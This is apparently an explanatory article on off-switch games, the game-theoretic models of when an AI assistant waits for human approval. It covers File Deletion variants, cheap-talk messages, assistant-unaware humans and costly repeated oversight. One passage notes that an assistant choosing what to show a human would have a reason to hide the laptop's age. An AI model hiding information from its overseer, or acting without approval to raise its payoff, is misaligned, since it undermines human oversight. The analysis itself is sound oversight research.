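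While she saw only the first digit, she refused requests on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. When the assistant had code A, this prevented a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and gave up a gain of 1 on version 1.0, so it was worth asking her. Once she sees the full number, she approves requests on version 1.1, because they might be about code B, which is worth +3 there. She still refuses on version 1.0, where code B would lose 5. For code A, her refusals now block only the gain of 1 and no longer prevent the loss of 2, so the assistant does better not to ask.

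The human makes better decisions with more information, even though the assistant consults her less. If the assistant kept asking about both types of code, her better knowledge would raise the expected payoff from 1 to 7/6. The assistant adds another 1/6 by running code A without asking.

The new pair also does some harm that the old one did not. When the human saw only the first digit, the code ran a third of the time and never did any damage. With the full number, it runs in five of the six cells, including code A on version 1.1, which lowers the payoff by 2. The gains in the other cells outweigh this loss, and the common payoff already counts it, so the players are right to accept it. But someone who monitored this system by counting incidents would see the first failures appear as the human got better information and the assistant asked fewer questions, and might well conclude that something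 had gone wrong.

We can extend the example to a human who sees nothing and to one who sees the type of code as well as the full version number.

| What the human sees | When the assistant waits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It never has to | 1/2 |
| The first digit | On both types of code | 1 |
| The full version number | On code B only | 4/3 |
| The full version number and the type of code | On both types of code | 5/3 |

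Each row gives the human more information than the row above. The payoff rises every time, and Theorem 4.7 shows that it can't fall. The amount of waiting rises, then falls, then rises again. So a designer who improved the human's information one step at a time, and checked after each step whether the assistant waited more, would be misled when waiting fell, because the payoff still rose.

### An assistant that cannot count the bugs

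An assistant with less information should not always wait more, contrary to the other half of the guess. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample in which an assistant fixes bugs. The human is a novice or an expert programmer, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her codebase has few, some or many bugs, each with probability 1/3 regardless of her skill. The assistant can try to fix all the bugs, but it sometimes introduces new ones.

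| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three levels apart should wait when there are few or some bugs and act when there are many. The human says ON if she is a novice and OFF if she is an expert. The assistant then fixes the bugs in only the four cells with a positive payoff, and the pair earns (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6, the most they could earn even if both players saw everything.

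Now suppose the assistant can tell when there are few bugs but can't distinguish "some" from "many". It should still wait when there are few, because an expert would lose 4 if it acted. Otherwise it should act, because an expert would stop it in cases worth −1 and +2, preventing a loss of 1 but giving up a gain of 2. The expected payoff falls to (2 + 3 + 4 − 1 + 2)/6 = 5/3.

The assistant that sees less therefore waits only on "few", which is one third of the time, while the one that sees more waits on "few" and "some", which is two thirds of the time. The assistant that sees less also causes harm that the other avoids, because it interferes with the work of experts who have some bugs.

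In this example, the human says ON as a novice and OFF as an expert, whichever version of the assistant she has. The assistant stops asking about "some" bugs because it can no longer identify the cases in which an expert's refusal would be right, whereas in the File Deletion variant it stopped asking about code A because her answers had changed.

If the assistant loses the rest of its information and knows nothing about the bugs, it waits every time again, and the pair earns 3/2. If it instead sees all three levels and the human's skill, it never has to wait. So as a fully informed assistant loses information, the share of cases in which it has to wait rises from none to two thirds, falls to one third, and then rises to all of them.

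### New information makes new outcomes reachable

Both examples have the same cause. The players' information limits the sets of states in which they can arrange for the action to be taken. An optimal pair of policies picks the best of these sets, and the assistant waits whenever it needs the human's decision to carry out that choice. More information can make new sets possible, and the best of them may require the human's decision less often.

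In the File Deletion variant, a human who sees only the first digit has to give the same answer on 1.0 and 1.1. The players can then reach 14 sets of cells, the best of which is the bottom row, worth 1. When she sees the full number, they can reach the same 14 sets and another 20.

Only two of the 20 new sets are worth more than 1. One contains all four cells on versions 1.1 and 2.0. It is worth 7/6, and the players can reach it with the assistant waiting on both types of code. The other adds code A on version 1.0, which leaves out only the cell worth −5. It is worth 4/3, but the assistant has to run code A without asking. If it waited on both types, the human would have to say ON for code A and OFF for code B on version 1.0, and she can't see which type it is. The players choose this second set because it is worth more, and the assistant waits less as a side effect.

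In the bug-fixing game, the best set contains every novice and only those experts who have many bugs. The assistant with the blurred view can't reach this set because it has to treat "some" and "many" alike. The assistant with the sharper view can reach it only by waiting more often, on "some" as well as "few", so that novices can approve and experts can refuse.

So Theorem 4.7 has no counterpart for waiting. The payoff depends only on what happens in each state, not on who decides, so there is no reason for the new best set to involve more or fewer human decisions.

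Garber and colleagues also describe waiting as a kind of communication. If the human knows the assistant's plan, a request can give her one bit of information about what the assistant has seen. In the File Deletion variant, the assistant always asks when she sees only the first digit of the version number, so she learns nothing from a request. When she sees the full number, she can infer from a request that the code is type B. This inference doesn't change her answers in this game, but on version 1.1 she knows that she is approving something worth +3, whereas without the inference she couldn't rule out −2.

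### How common such cases are

Each proposition states only that at least one such game exists. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are "natural", meaning that they arise often in the real world.

In some games, the assistant does consult the human more when she knows more or when it knows less, as most people would expect. One example is the original File Deletion Game, which has two versions and two types of code. If the human doesn't know her version, the assistant never needs to ask her. Telling her the version makes the assistant wait for her decision when the code is modern. If the assistant can no longer see the type of code, it always waits.

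The reversal in the File Deletion variant holds over a range of payoffs. Code A is worth +1 on version 1.0, but at any value between 0 and 2, showing the human her full version number makes the assistant stop asking about code A. If the value is below 0, stopping code A on version 1.0 is the right decision, so the assistant asks about both types of code whether or not she sees the second digit. If it is above 2, code A is valuable enough that the assistant runs it without asking in either case.

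In the bug-fixing game, taking information away from the assistant can make it wait less or more, depending on the size of one payoff. The payoff for an expert with many bugs is +2, and any value above 1 gives the same reversal. If it is between 0 and 1, the assistant with the blurred view always waits, because an expert's refusal now prevents more harm than it gives up in benefit. The assistant with the sharper view still acts when there are many bugs, so taking information away makes the assistant wait more, as one would naturally guess. The players, their observations and the sign of every payoff are the same in both cases.

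It is hard to predict from a general description of who knows what whether a better-informed human will be consulted more or less often. We would need to know which mistakes her refusals would prevent, and which good actions they would block, after each thing the assistant might see. A designer will rarely know this for a real system. That is a reason to doubt that informing the overseer always leads to more requests for approval, but not a reason to believe that it always leads to fewer.

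The examples also give no reason to withhold information from the human. In the File Deletion variant, the optimal pair's payoff is a third higher when the human sees the whole version number. But how often an assistant asks is an unreliable measure of progress. The pair may be working together better than before if the assistant asks less after its overseer gets better tools, but worse if it asks less after losing some of its own information, as the bug-fixing assistant does.

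## How messages change the assistant's willingness to wait

In the games so far, the players couldn't talk to each other, so the human could only infer what the assistant had seen from the fact that it was asking. Real assistants can usually describe what they have found, and people can tell them things in advance. Such messages often make the assistant more willing to wait, because they narrow the gap in information that gave it a reason not to. But Garber and colleagues prove that one extra message can also make it less willing.

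### What the human can infer from a request

A request can give one bit of information to a human who knows the assistant's plan. Let W be the set of observations after which it waits. When the assistant asks, a human who has observed h should say ON if

E[u_a − u_o | O_H = h, O_A ∈ W] > 0

and OFF if this average is negative. The request adds only the condition O_A ∈ W, which answers one yes-or-no question about the assistant's observation.

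In the File Deletion Game, the human would give the same answers even if she inferred nothing from the assistant's request. But she needs that inference in the game of two numbers, where the action is worth +2 if the players' numbers differ and −1 if they match. Without it, the action looks worth ½ on average whichever number she has, so she approves every request and both players earn ½ on average. In one of the two optimal pairs of strategies, the assistant acts when it has a 1 and waits when it has a 2. A human with a 2 can then infer from a request that the numbers match, so she refuses, and the expected payoff rises to 3/4. Similarly, in Tong's model, some requests prevent harm only if the human treats them as evidence of what the AI has seen.

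If the assistant asked the human after seeing either number, she couldn't tell from a request which one it had seen. Its requests are informative only if there are some observations after which it doesn't ask, and it has to decide those cases without her. With a separate message, it could tell her its number and still leave the decision to her.

### Free messages

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose choice then affects them both. The sender in effect divides the possible observations into groups and reveals only which group contains the true one. Crawford and Sobel also found that, in one sense, these reports are more informative when the two players' preferences are more alike.

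Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes (*Lecture 4*, 2024) give a small example of how a conflict of interest limits what a sender can convey. The sender sees 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants to choose the true number, but the sender wants a choice that is 3/16 higher. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because 1/4 is closer than 0 to the 3/16 it wants. The receiver therefore can't trust exact reports.

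Players with a common payoff have no such reason to mislead each other. Wolitzky notes that when sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. But there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are meaningless and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can escape it alone, since there is no point in sending informative messages to someone who ignores them, or in listening to meaningless ones.

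Garber and colleagues add a single round of cheap talk to the PO-OSG. Each player has a message set, the list of messages that player can send. After both players receive their observations and before the assistant chooses, they simultaneously send one message each. The assistant then chooses knowing the human's message, and if it waits, the human responds knowing the assistant's. Since neither message can depend on the other, the human can't ask a question and get a reply. A message set with only one message conveys no information, because the receiver already knows what the message will be.

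Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game can send one of two messages, "legacy" or "modern". It can then always wait and report the type of code, and the human can approve only compatible code, which earns them the ideal payoff of 2. Without messages, the assistant waits half the time and they earn 7/4. Messages help because the human can use a different approval rule for each one, so the players can reach all 16 sets of cells instead of 14.

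If the human has the two messages instead, she reports her version, and the assistant runs compatible code and drops the rest without ever waiting. They again earn 2. Perfect communication can therefore lead to complete deference or to none, depending on who sends the messages.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies messages from the human to the AI. In its model, the human sends a robot a set of comparisons between options, such as recipes for risotto. The robot estimates her preferences from these and then acts, waits or does nothing. Because the robot tries to maximise her payoff, an honest message is always best for her, except possibly in one-off games where random noise affects her choices. By assumption, the robot treats each message as real evidence about her preferences, which rules out babbling.

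### More messages never lower the best payoff

Garber and colleagues call one message system more expressive than another if each player has at least as many messages in it. Only the number of messages counts, since a message has no meaning until the players agree on what it means. They prove that making a system more expressive never lowers the optimal payoff.

Larger message sets can't lower the best payoff the players can reach. We can rename the messages so that each player's larger set contains the smaller one. The players can then follow the plans that were optimal before, never send the new messages, and get the same payoff. Their plans must also include a response to the new messages, but any response will do because those messages never arrive.

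Like the theorem about observations, this result compares only the best pairs of plans, so players who babble gain nothing from a larger vocabulary.

There is also a ceiling on what messages can achieve. Let v(h, o) be the average of u_a − u_o given both players' observations. However much they talk, the players can't gain more over never taking the action than

E[max(v(O_H, O_A), 0)]

which is what a single decision-maker who saw both observations would gain.

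### When one player can report everything

The players can do as well as if they shared all their observations, provided that at least one of them has as many messages as possible observations. If the assistant has that many, it can tell the human exactly what it saw. She then knows everything it knows, so by Proposition 4.3 there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. If the human has that many, she can tell the assistant everything she saw, and there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. If both have enough messages, optimal pairs of both kinds exist.

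An assistant can report everything it has observed only if it has a different message for each possible observation. If it has checked 20 separate yes-or-no facts, it needs 2²⁰ messages, or just over a million. A written report can easily cover 20 facts, but if the overseer has time to take in only two, the assistant has in effect four messages. The most realistic cases are therefore probably those in which a player can report something but not everything.

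Benavoli and colleagues look more closely at a robot that has no uncertainty left because the human has told it everything. As in the original game, the robot loses nothing by waiting for a rational human. If she sometimes decides wrongly, waiting is never optimal, because the robot can only lose by letting her correct it. If exchanging messages reduces the payoff, the robot never waits even for a rational human, because asking her takes one more exchange.

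These results depend on how certain the robot is, regardless of whether it is right. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the human's message was a set of 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never waited. The comparisons left her preferences uncertain, but the robot treated its estimate as certain. Incomplete messages can therefore stop an assistant from waiting if it doesn't keep track of what it still doesn't know.

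### An extra message that makes the assistant ask less

When communication falls between silence and full reports, giving the assistant an additional message can make it wait less. Garber and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, which is easier to follow as a story with one payoff changed.

Rob has found something for Alice to do at the weekend, and has to decide whether to book it. It is a flight to Paris with probability p, a flight to Rome with probability p, or a ticket for a local concert with probability 1 − 2p, where p is between 0 and ½. Only Rob knows what he has found. Alice may have work in Paris, have work in Rome, have to stay at home or be completely free. These four cases are equally likely, and only Alice knows which is true.

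The table gives the payoff from booking, multiplied by the probability of what Rob has found. For example, the actual payoff from booking the flight to Paris is 5/p if Alice has work there. With this scaling, the expected payoff of any plan is the sum of the cells in which the booking happens, divided by 4.

| Alice's weekend | Flight to Paris | Flight to Rome | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in Paris | +5 | −10 | −1 |
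| Work in Rome | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| At home | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Free | +10 | +10 | +10 |

**One message.** Rob can ask whether to book what he has found, but he can't tell Alice what it is. If he always asks, she should approve only when she is free, since the payoffs in every other row add up to a loss. They earn 30/4. If he books the concert without asking and asks only about flights, she still approves only when she is free. The flights then contribute 20 and the concert −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5, so they earn only 29.5/4, and Rob should always ask.

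With two messages, Rob can tell Alice which flight he has found. She approves a flight if she has work in that city or is free, so each flight contributes 15. But Rob has no message left for the concert. If he books it without asking, it contributes 9.5 as before, and they earn 39.5/4. If he asks about it using the message for Rome, Alice will approve when she has work in Rome, because the flight would be worth 5 to her and the concert would lose only 1. The concert then contributes −1 + 10 = 9, and they earn 39/4. So Rob should book the concert without asking.

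With three messages, Rob can tell Alice exactly what he has found. She approves the concert when she is at home or free, so the concert contributes 11.5, and they earn 41.5/4. Rob should again always ask.

| Rob's messages | Always asks | Books the concert without asking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30/4 | 29.5/4 |
| Two | 39/4 | 39.5/4 |
| Three | 41.5/4 | 39.5/4 |

Each entry is the best payoff Rob and Alice can reach with that approach, and in every row no plan beats the better of the two. As Rob's vocabulary grows, he goes from always waiting, to waiting with probability 2p, to always waiting again. If each flight has probability p = 1%, adding the second message reduces how often he waits from every time to 2% of the time.

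When Rob has only one message, Alice refuses everything unless she is free. This works well enough for the concert, because her refusals prevent two losses of 1 and give up a gain of only 1.5. With two messages, she can give answers that suit each flight, but neither set of answers suits the concert. Rob therefore uses his messages for the flights, where the stakes are highest, and handles the concert himself. The payoff rises by nearly a third, entirely because of better decisions about flights.

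Rob also gains little by not asking. With two messages, an assistant that had to wait every time would lose only 0.5 of its expected payoff of 39.5, or about 1%.

In the original example, the concert is worth 1 instead of 1.5 when Alice is at home, and the proof doesn't quite work. With two messages, booking the concert without asking then earns 39/4, the same as always asking, so always waiting is still optimal and Rob has no need to wait less. The tie is missing from the printed proof because its list of plans omits those in which Rob waits after every observation and uses one message for two of them. The proposition is still correct, and setting the concert's value when Alice is at home to anything strictly between 1 and 2 repairs the proof and gives the pattern in the table.

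The reversal can also occur when Rob can already send informative messages. Suppose there is also a flight to Madrid and a fifth kind of weekend with work in Madrid, following the same pattern of payoffs, and the concert is worth 2.5 when Alice is at home. Always asking is then best with one or two messages. With three, Rob should tell Alice which flight he has found and book the concert without asking, which earns 54.5/5 compared with 54/5 for always asking. With four, always asking is best again.

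### Taking away the human's message

Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant does not always ask the human more when she can tell it less, even though it never has to consult a human who can report everything. The two results about messages are Propositions 5.8 and 5.9 in the AAAI conference version, and 5.7 and 5.8 in the longer preprint, which contains the proofs.

Their second example is also abstract, but it fits a simple story about software. The human is working on project 1 or project 2, and the project is either open to changes or frozen before a release. Only she knows which project it is and whether it is frozen. The assistant has prepared one of five changes, and only it knows which:

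- **X:** a major update that suits either project but does damage during a freeze
- **A:** a small fix for project 1 that is safe even during a freeze
- **B:** a small fix for project 1 that does damage during a freeze
- **C:** a small fix for project 2 that is safe even during a freeze
- **D:** a small fix for project 2 that does damage during a freeze

Applying a fix to the wrong project always does damage. All 20 combinations are equally likely, and the payoff is 0 if the assistant makes no change.

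| | X | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1, open | +10 | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| Project 1, frozen | −30 | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Project 2, open | +10 | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Project 2, frozen | −30 | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

If neither player can send messages, the assistant should ask and wait only when it has prepared the major update, which is one fifth of the time, and switch itself off otherwise. The human approves if her project is open, and they earn (10 + 10)/20 = 1 on average. The assistant can't usefully ask about the small fixes, because the human would mistake a request about fix B for one about the update and approve it on project 2, where the fix loses 30.

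Now suppose the human can send one of two messages. She should use them to tell the assistant which project she is working on. If it is project 1, the assistant applies fix A at once, asks about the update and fix B, and drops fixes C and D. If it is project 2, the assistant applies fix C at once, asks about the update and fix D, and drops fixes A and B. As before, the human approves requests if the project is open. Every change with a positive payoff now goes ahead and no others do, so the human and the assistant earn 26/20 = 1.3. The assistant waits two fifths of the time, twice as often as it would without the message.

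No other use of the message would do as well. Suppose the human sent the same message in two rows from different projects. Fix A should go ahead in the project 1 row but not in the project 2 row, and the reverse is true of fix C. The assistant can't tell the two rows apart, so it would have to wait with either fix. The human would then have to approve fix A and refuse fix C in the same row, but she can't tell which fix the assistant has prepared. Earning 1.3 therefore requires a message that identifies the project, and this determines every other choice.

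An assistant can wait less often without acting on its own more often. Without the message, it asks half as often as it does with the message, but it never makes a change on its own. It drops all the small fixes because it can't tell where they belong. With the message, it applies a fix without asking one fifth of the time. Removing the message would therefore suit someone who wanted no unapproved changes, but not someone who wanted more requests for approval.

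If the human had four messages, she could also report whether the project is frozen. The assistant would then know everything she knows and would never have to wait. So the share of cases in which it has to wait rises from one fifth with one message to two fifths with two, then falls to zero with four.

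## What happens when the human infers nothing from being asked

In the games so far, the human knew the assistant's plan and could infer something about its observation from a request. Real users often don't know when their assistant asks, so they may judge a proposed action only by what they can see for themselves. An assistant has no reason to use requests as signals to someone who infers nothing from them, so we might expect it to ask such a person more often. Garber and colleagues show that it may still act without asking, and that giving the human more information can still make it ask less.

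### Deciding from her own observation

An assistant-unaware human who has observed h says ON if

E[u_a − u_o | O_H = h] > 0

and OFF if this average is negative. If it is exactly zero, she may say either. A fully rational human uses the same rule but also takes into account that the assistant chose to wait. The assistant-unaware human knows that the assistant has asked her, but this doesn't change her view of the action.

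Garber and colleagues pair the human with an assistant that knows her decision rule and responds optimally to it. They call the result an A-unaware optimal policy pair, although their Definition 6.2 misprints this as "A-aware". Pairs in which she decides differently may have a higher payoff.

The two players still earn at least as much together as either would alone. The assistant could always wait, so that the human makes every decision as well as her own observation allows, or it could never wait and make every decision itself. Its best reply does at least as well as either plan. An assistant with redundant observations can still always wait for the human, because it has nothing to tell her that would improve her answers.

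### How people reason about other players

The assistant-unaware human is a level-1 player in level-k reasoning, a theory of how people play a game that is new to them. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. The assistant-unaware human therefore answers as if the assistant chose at random, in which case its requests would reveal nothing. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) describes the same behavior in bidders who expect their rivals to bid at random and so learn nothing about an object's value from winning it.

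Garber and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that people reason in this way. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had 88 students play 16 games without showing them results between games. In each game, a player earned more by guessing closer to a given multiple of the partner's guess. The guesses of 43 students exactly matched one of the rules under study in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and 8 followed standard game theory. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, use a similar model in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. They find that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games, which in their model means that about a third of players take one step, a quarter take two and a fifth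 take three or more.

In an off-switch game, a second step of reasoning doesn't help the human interpret requests. A level-1 assistant expects her to answer at random, so waiting earns it the average of the payoffs from acting and from switching off. Unless those payoffs are equal, one of the two options is better than waiting, so the assistant never asks. A level-2 human therefore doesn't expect any requests. In Camerer and colleagues' model, she would attribute a request to an assistant that chooses at random, and again infer nothing. She has to reason at level 3 to expect the assistant to ask after some observations and not after others, and few of the students reasoned that far.

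But the students in the guessing games had no private information, so those experiments measure how many steps people take, not whether they learn from what others do. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews more direct evidence, including experiments on company takeovers. Suppose a company is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer at least as high. The owner therefore accepts an offer of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. On average, such a company is worth 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. A buyer who infers nothing from the owner's acceptance expects it to be worth 75. Buyers in these experiments often bid far too much. In one version, a computer with a known strategy played the owner, and buyers still made the wrong offers.

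People seem to do better when they see the other player's action before choosing their own. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) cites experiments in which bidders make this mistake less often if they can watch others bid than if everyone submits a sealed bid. The buyer in the takeover game has to imagine the owner's acceptance in advance, but the human in an off-switch game answers a request she has already received. She may therefore infer more than the takeover experiments suggest, if she knows in which situations the assistant asks. The assistant-unaware human is probably a better model of someone who has just started using an assistant than of someone who knows how it behaves.

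### Why the assistant still acts without asking

In the File Deletion Game and in both examples of changed information, the assistant-unaware human gives the same answers as the human in the optimal pair. The table shows how much the action is worth to her on average, given only what she sees.

| Game | What she sees | Average payoff | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| File Deletion | Version 1.0 | −1 | OFF |
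| | Version 2.0 | +2 | ON |
| Variant, first digit only | 1 | −3/4 | OFF |
| | 2 | +3 | ON |
| Variant, full version number | 1.0 | −2 | OFF |
| | 1.1 | +1/2 | ON |
| | 2.0 | +3 | ON |
| Bug fixing | She is a novice | +3 | ON |
| | She is an expert | −1 | OFF |

Since the human's answers are the same, so are the assistant's best replies and the payoffs. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant still runs legacy code without asking. In the variant, it still stops asking about code A once she can see the full version number. In the bug-fixing game, it still asks less when it can't distinguish "some" bugs from "many". Garber and colleagues state the results about changed information as Proposition 6.4.

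The assistant in these games acts without asking because it can predict that the human's refusals would, on balance, block good actions, not because doing so makes its other requests more informative. That reason is enough for it to run legacy code at once, for example, whether or not the human infers anything when it asks about modern code.

Garber and colleagues write that all their counterintuitive results hold for an assistant-unaware human, but Proposition 6.4 covers only changes in what the players observe. The result about giving the assistant an extra message can't hold, because this human ignores the assistant's messages. In the example where Rob looks for something for Alice to do at the weekend, an assistant-unaware Alice approves bookings only when she is free, whatever Rob tells her. So Rob should always ask, and they earn 30/4 however many messages he has. If she listened, three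 messages would be enough to earn 41.5/4.

### When the inference matters

What the human infers from a request changes her answer only if the action is good on average across everything the assistant might have seen but bad on average across the cases in which it asks, or the reverse. This happens in the game of two numbers but not in the File Deletion variant. In the game of two numbers, the optimal pair earns 3/4. An assistant-unaware human, who infers nothing from being asked, approves every request, so waiting has the same result as acting. The assistant then can't do better than let the action happen every time, which earns 1/2, a third less than the best possible payoff.

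### How informing the human can lower the payoff

With an optimal pair, giving either player more information never lowers the payoff. Proposition 6.3 shows that more information can lower it if the human is assistant-unaware. Garber and colleagues give an abstract example, which we retell here with the same payoffs as a story about software updates. The assistant has prepared either a light update or a full one for a machine that is a new laptop, an old laptop or a server. All six combinations are equally likely, and only the assistant knows which update it is.

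| | Light update | Full update |
|---|---|---|
| New laptop | +1 | +1 |
| Old laptop | +2 | −3 |
| Server | −4 | −4 |

Suppose first that the human can see only whether the machine is a laptop or a server. An update to a laptop is worth (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 1/4 on average, so she approves it, and she refuses all updates to servers. The assistant should ask about the light update, which she will allow on both laptops. It should drop the full update, because she would approve that on both laptops too, gaining 1 on the new one and losing 3 on the old one. She and the assistant then earn (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

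If she can also see how old the laptop is, she still approves updates to a new one. But an update to an old laptop is worth (2 − 3)/2 = −1/2 on average, so she refuses it. The assistant should now ask about both updates, since she allows them only on new laptops, where both are safe. This gives a payoff of (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. Her extra information makes the assistant ask twice as often and lowers the payoff by a third.

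A human who knew the assistant's plan could avoid this loss. If the assistant always dropped the full update, she could infer that any request was about the light one and approve it on old laptops too, which would again earn 1/2. But if the assistant dropped the full update while she went on refusing requests on old laptops, they would earn only 1/6. And as long as the assistant asks about both updates, she is right to refuse those requests. Their current plans are therefore best replies to each other, and the players can do better only by changing both.

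The proof that information never lowers the optimal payoff assumes the players can ignore what they see. Here the human would do better to ignore the laptop's age, but her rule requires her to use it. An assistant that could choose what to show her would therefore have a reason to hide the age.

### Why informing the assistant never does

The other half of Proposition 6.3 is that giving the assistant more information never lowers the payoff. The human's answers depend only on her own observation, so they stay the same whatever the assistant can see, and the assistant can treat her as part of the environment. Each of its three options has a definite payoff once we fix the state and her observation. Waiting, for example, gives u_a if her observation leads her to say ON and u_o if it leads her to say OFF.

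If the human infers nothing from being asked, the assistant is the only decision-maker, so Blackwell's theorem applies and giving the assistant a more informative observation can't lower the payoff. But changing what the human sees may change her answers, and the assistant may then face a worse environment, as it does in the update example.

### Computing the best plans

The assistant's problem is also much easier to solve when the human is assistant-unaware. In general, deciding whether some pair of plans reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. Checking a proposed pair is quick, but Garber and colleagues show that a fast method for finding a pair that reaches the payoff would also solve MAX-CUT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be split into two groups with at least k links between them.

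A network with n points can be turned into an off-switch game in which each player sees one point, chosen independently and at random. The action is worth n² if a link joins the two points, −n⁴ if they are the same point, and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0.

Suppose the points can be split into two groups with k links between them. The assistant can wait when its point is in the first group and switch off otherwise, while the human says ON when her point is in the second group. The action then happens on k linked pairs, each with probability 1/n² and payoff n², so the expected payoff is k.

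Conversely, suppose some pair of plans earns at least k, where k is positive. The action can never happen when both players see the same point, because that single loss would outweigh all the possible gains. So the assistant never acts without asking, and there is no point at which it would ask and the human would say ON. The points where she says ON form one group, and the rest form another. The payoff can't exceed the number of links between the two groups, so there are at least k such links.

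With an assistant-unaware human, two steps give the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the size of the game:

1. For each thing the human might see, work out the average of u_a − u_o. She says ON if it is positive and OFF if it is negative.
2. For each thing the assistant might see, work out the expected payoffs of acting, waiting and switching off, given her answers, and choose the highest.

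The first step computes one average for each of her possible observations instead of searching through all her possible plans. The second step, as given in Garber and colleagues' appendix, has a small error. It tells the assistant to act whenever acting is better than waiting, even if switching off is better still. For example, in the version of the File Deletion Game where legacy code loses 4 on version 2.0, waiting with legacy code earns −2, acting earns −0.5 and switching off earns 0. Comparing all three options corrects the error and is just as fast.

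The method is fast because it doesn't search for the best pair of plans, and the pair it finds can be much worse. In the network game, the possible match makes the action look harmful on average whichever point the human sees, so an assistant-unaware human always says OFF and the players earn 0. The best pair earns an amount equal to the largest possible number of links between two groups, which is at least half the links in the network.

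## When asking is costly and the two sides meet repeatedly

To answer an assistant's request, a person has to stop what she is doing, understand the proposal and decide, while the assistant waits. The original off-switch game leaves this out. Suppose each request lowers the common payoff by c. Asking is then the best choice only if the human's decision adds at least c to the payoff the assistant could achieve alone. When Rob thinks a hotel booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, her decision adds 8, so he should ask unless the request lowers the payoff by more than 8. When he is 90% sure that she will like the hotel, her decision adds only 0.5, which almost any interruption would outweigh. Both examples assume that Alice is fully rational and knows exactly what the booking is worth to her.

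In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave make the same point with a household robot that, each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion, asks whether it should shut off. It would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would need so much attention as to be practically useless. The best assistant will therefore sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking, though it will still shut down if someone tells it to. Freedman and Gleave aren't sure whether to call such an assistant corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct or stop it, and they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

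Some models give each query a negative score, as *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (2024) recommends. But the burden of one request may depend on how many others there are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a coding agent that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. All the requests draw on the reviewer's limited attention, so requests about routine actions leave less for the dangerous one. Safety is then highest when the agent asks about only some of its actions, even if we ignore the reviewer's time.

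Repetition creates a different problem, because an AI that shuts down gives up every later round. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which the AI can propose either of two actions. If the human responds to the first proposal by telling it to shut off, the AI can infer that this action is bad. But the other action may be good, and the AI has 99 rounds left to find out, so it does better to stay on. Adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the AI running, solves this. A human who wanted to hear other proposals would say "wait", so the AI has no reason to ignore an instruction to shut off.

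### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a repeated interaction. In each round, a pretrained system proposes an action, and the assistant either plays (carries it out) or asks. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust the assistant or to oversee it. If the assistant asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the proposal goes ahead. Asking and overseeing each lower the payoff a little, and unsafe actions lower it a lot. Both players see the whole state, so neither has private information.

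In one of Overman and Bayati's examples, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Asking at every step gives an average payoff of about −18 and never asking gives −32, but asking only about these two points gives a positive payoff. Overman and Bayati trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model on tasks like this, one as the assistant and one as the human. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The two models learned to coordinate without talking to each other, but the descriptions they both received spelled out what was risky. The experiment also doesn't show how a real person would respond.

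### A hazard that only the robot can see

Tong keeps these moves but gives each player private information. The human knows her own values, and the assistant knows whether its proposal is harmful. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reaching grasp. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator on the floor can't see this and has no background in robotics. The table gives the probability of each outcome and its value to her.

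| Outcome | If the shelf is broken | If the shelf is sound | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples and blocks the aisle | 70% | 0% | −1000 |
| The robot drops the item | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal retrieval | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Retrieval 30% faster | 0% | 80% | +500 |
| Faster, but slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |

The robot knows which column of probabilities applies, and the operator knows the values. Neither can work out the value of the retrieval alone. If θ stands for the operator's values and ω for the condition of the shelf, it is

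f(θ, ω) = Σ O_ω(o) × R_θ(o)

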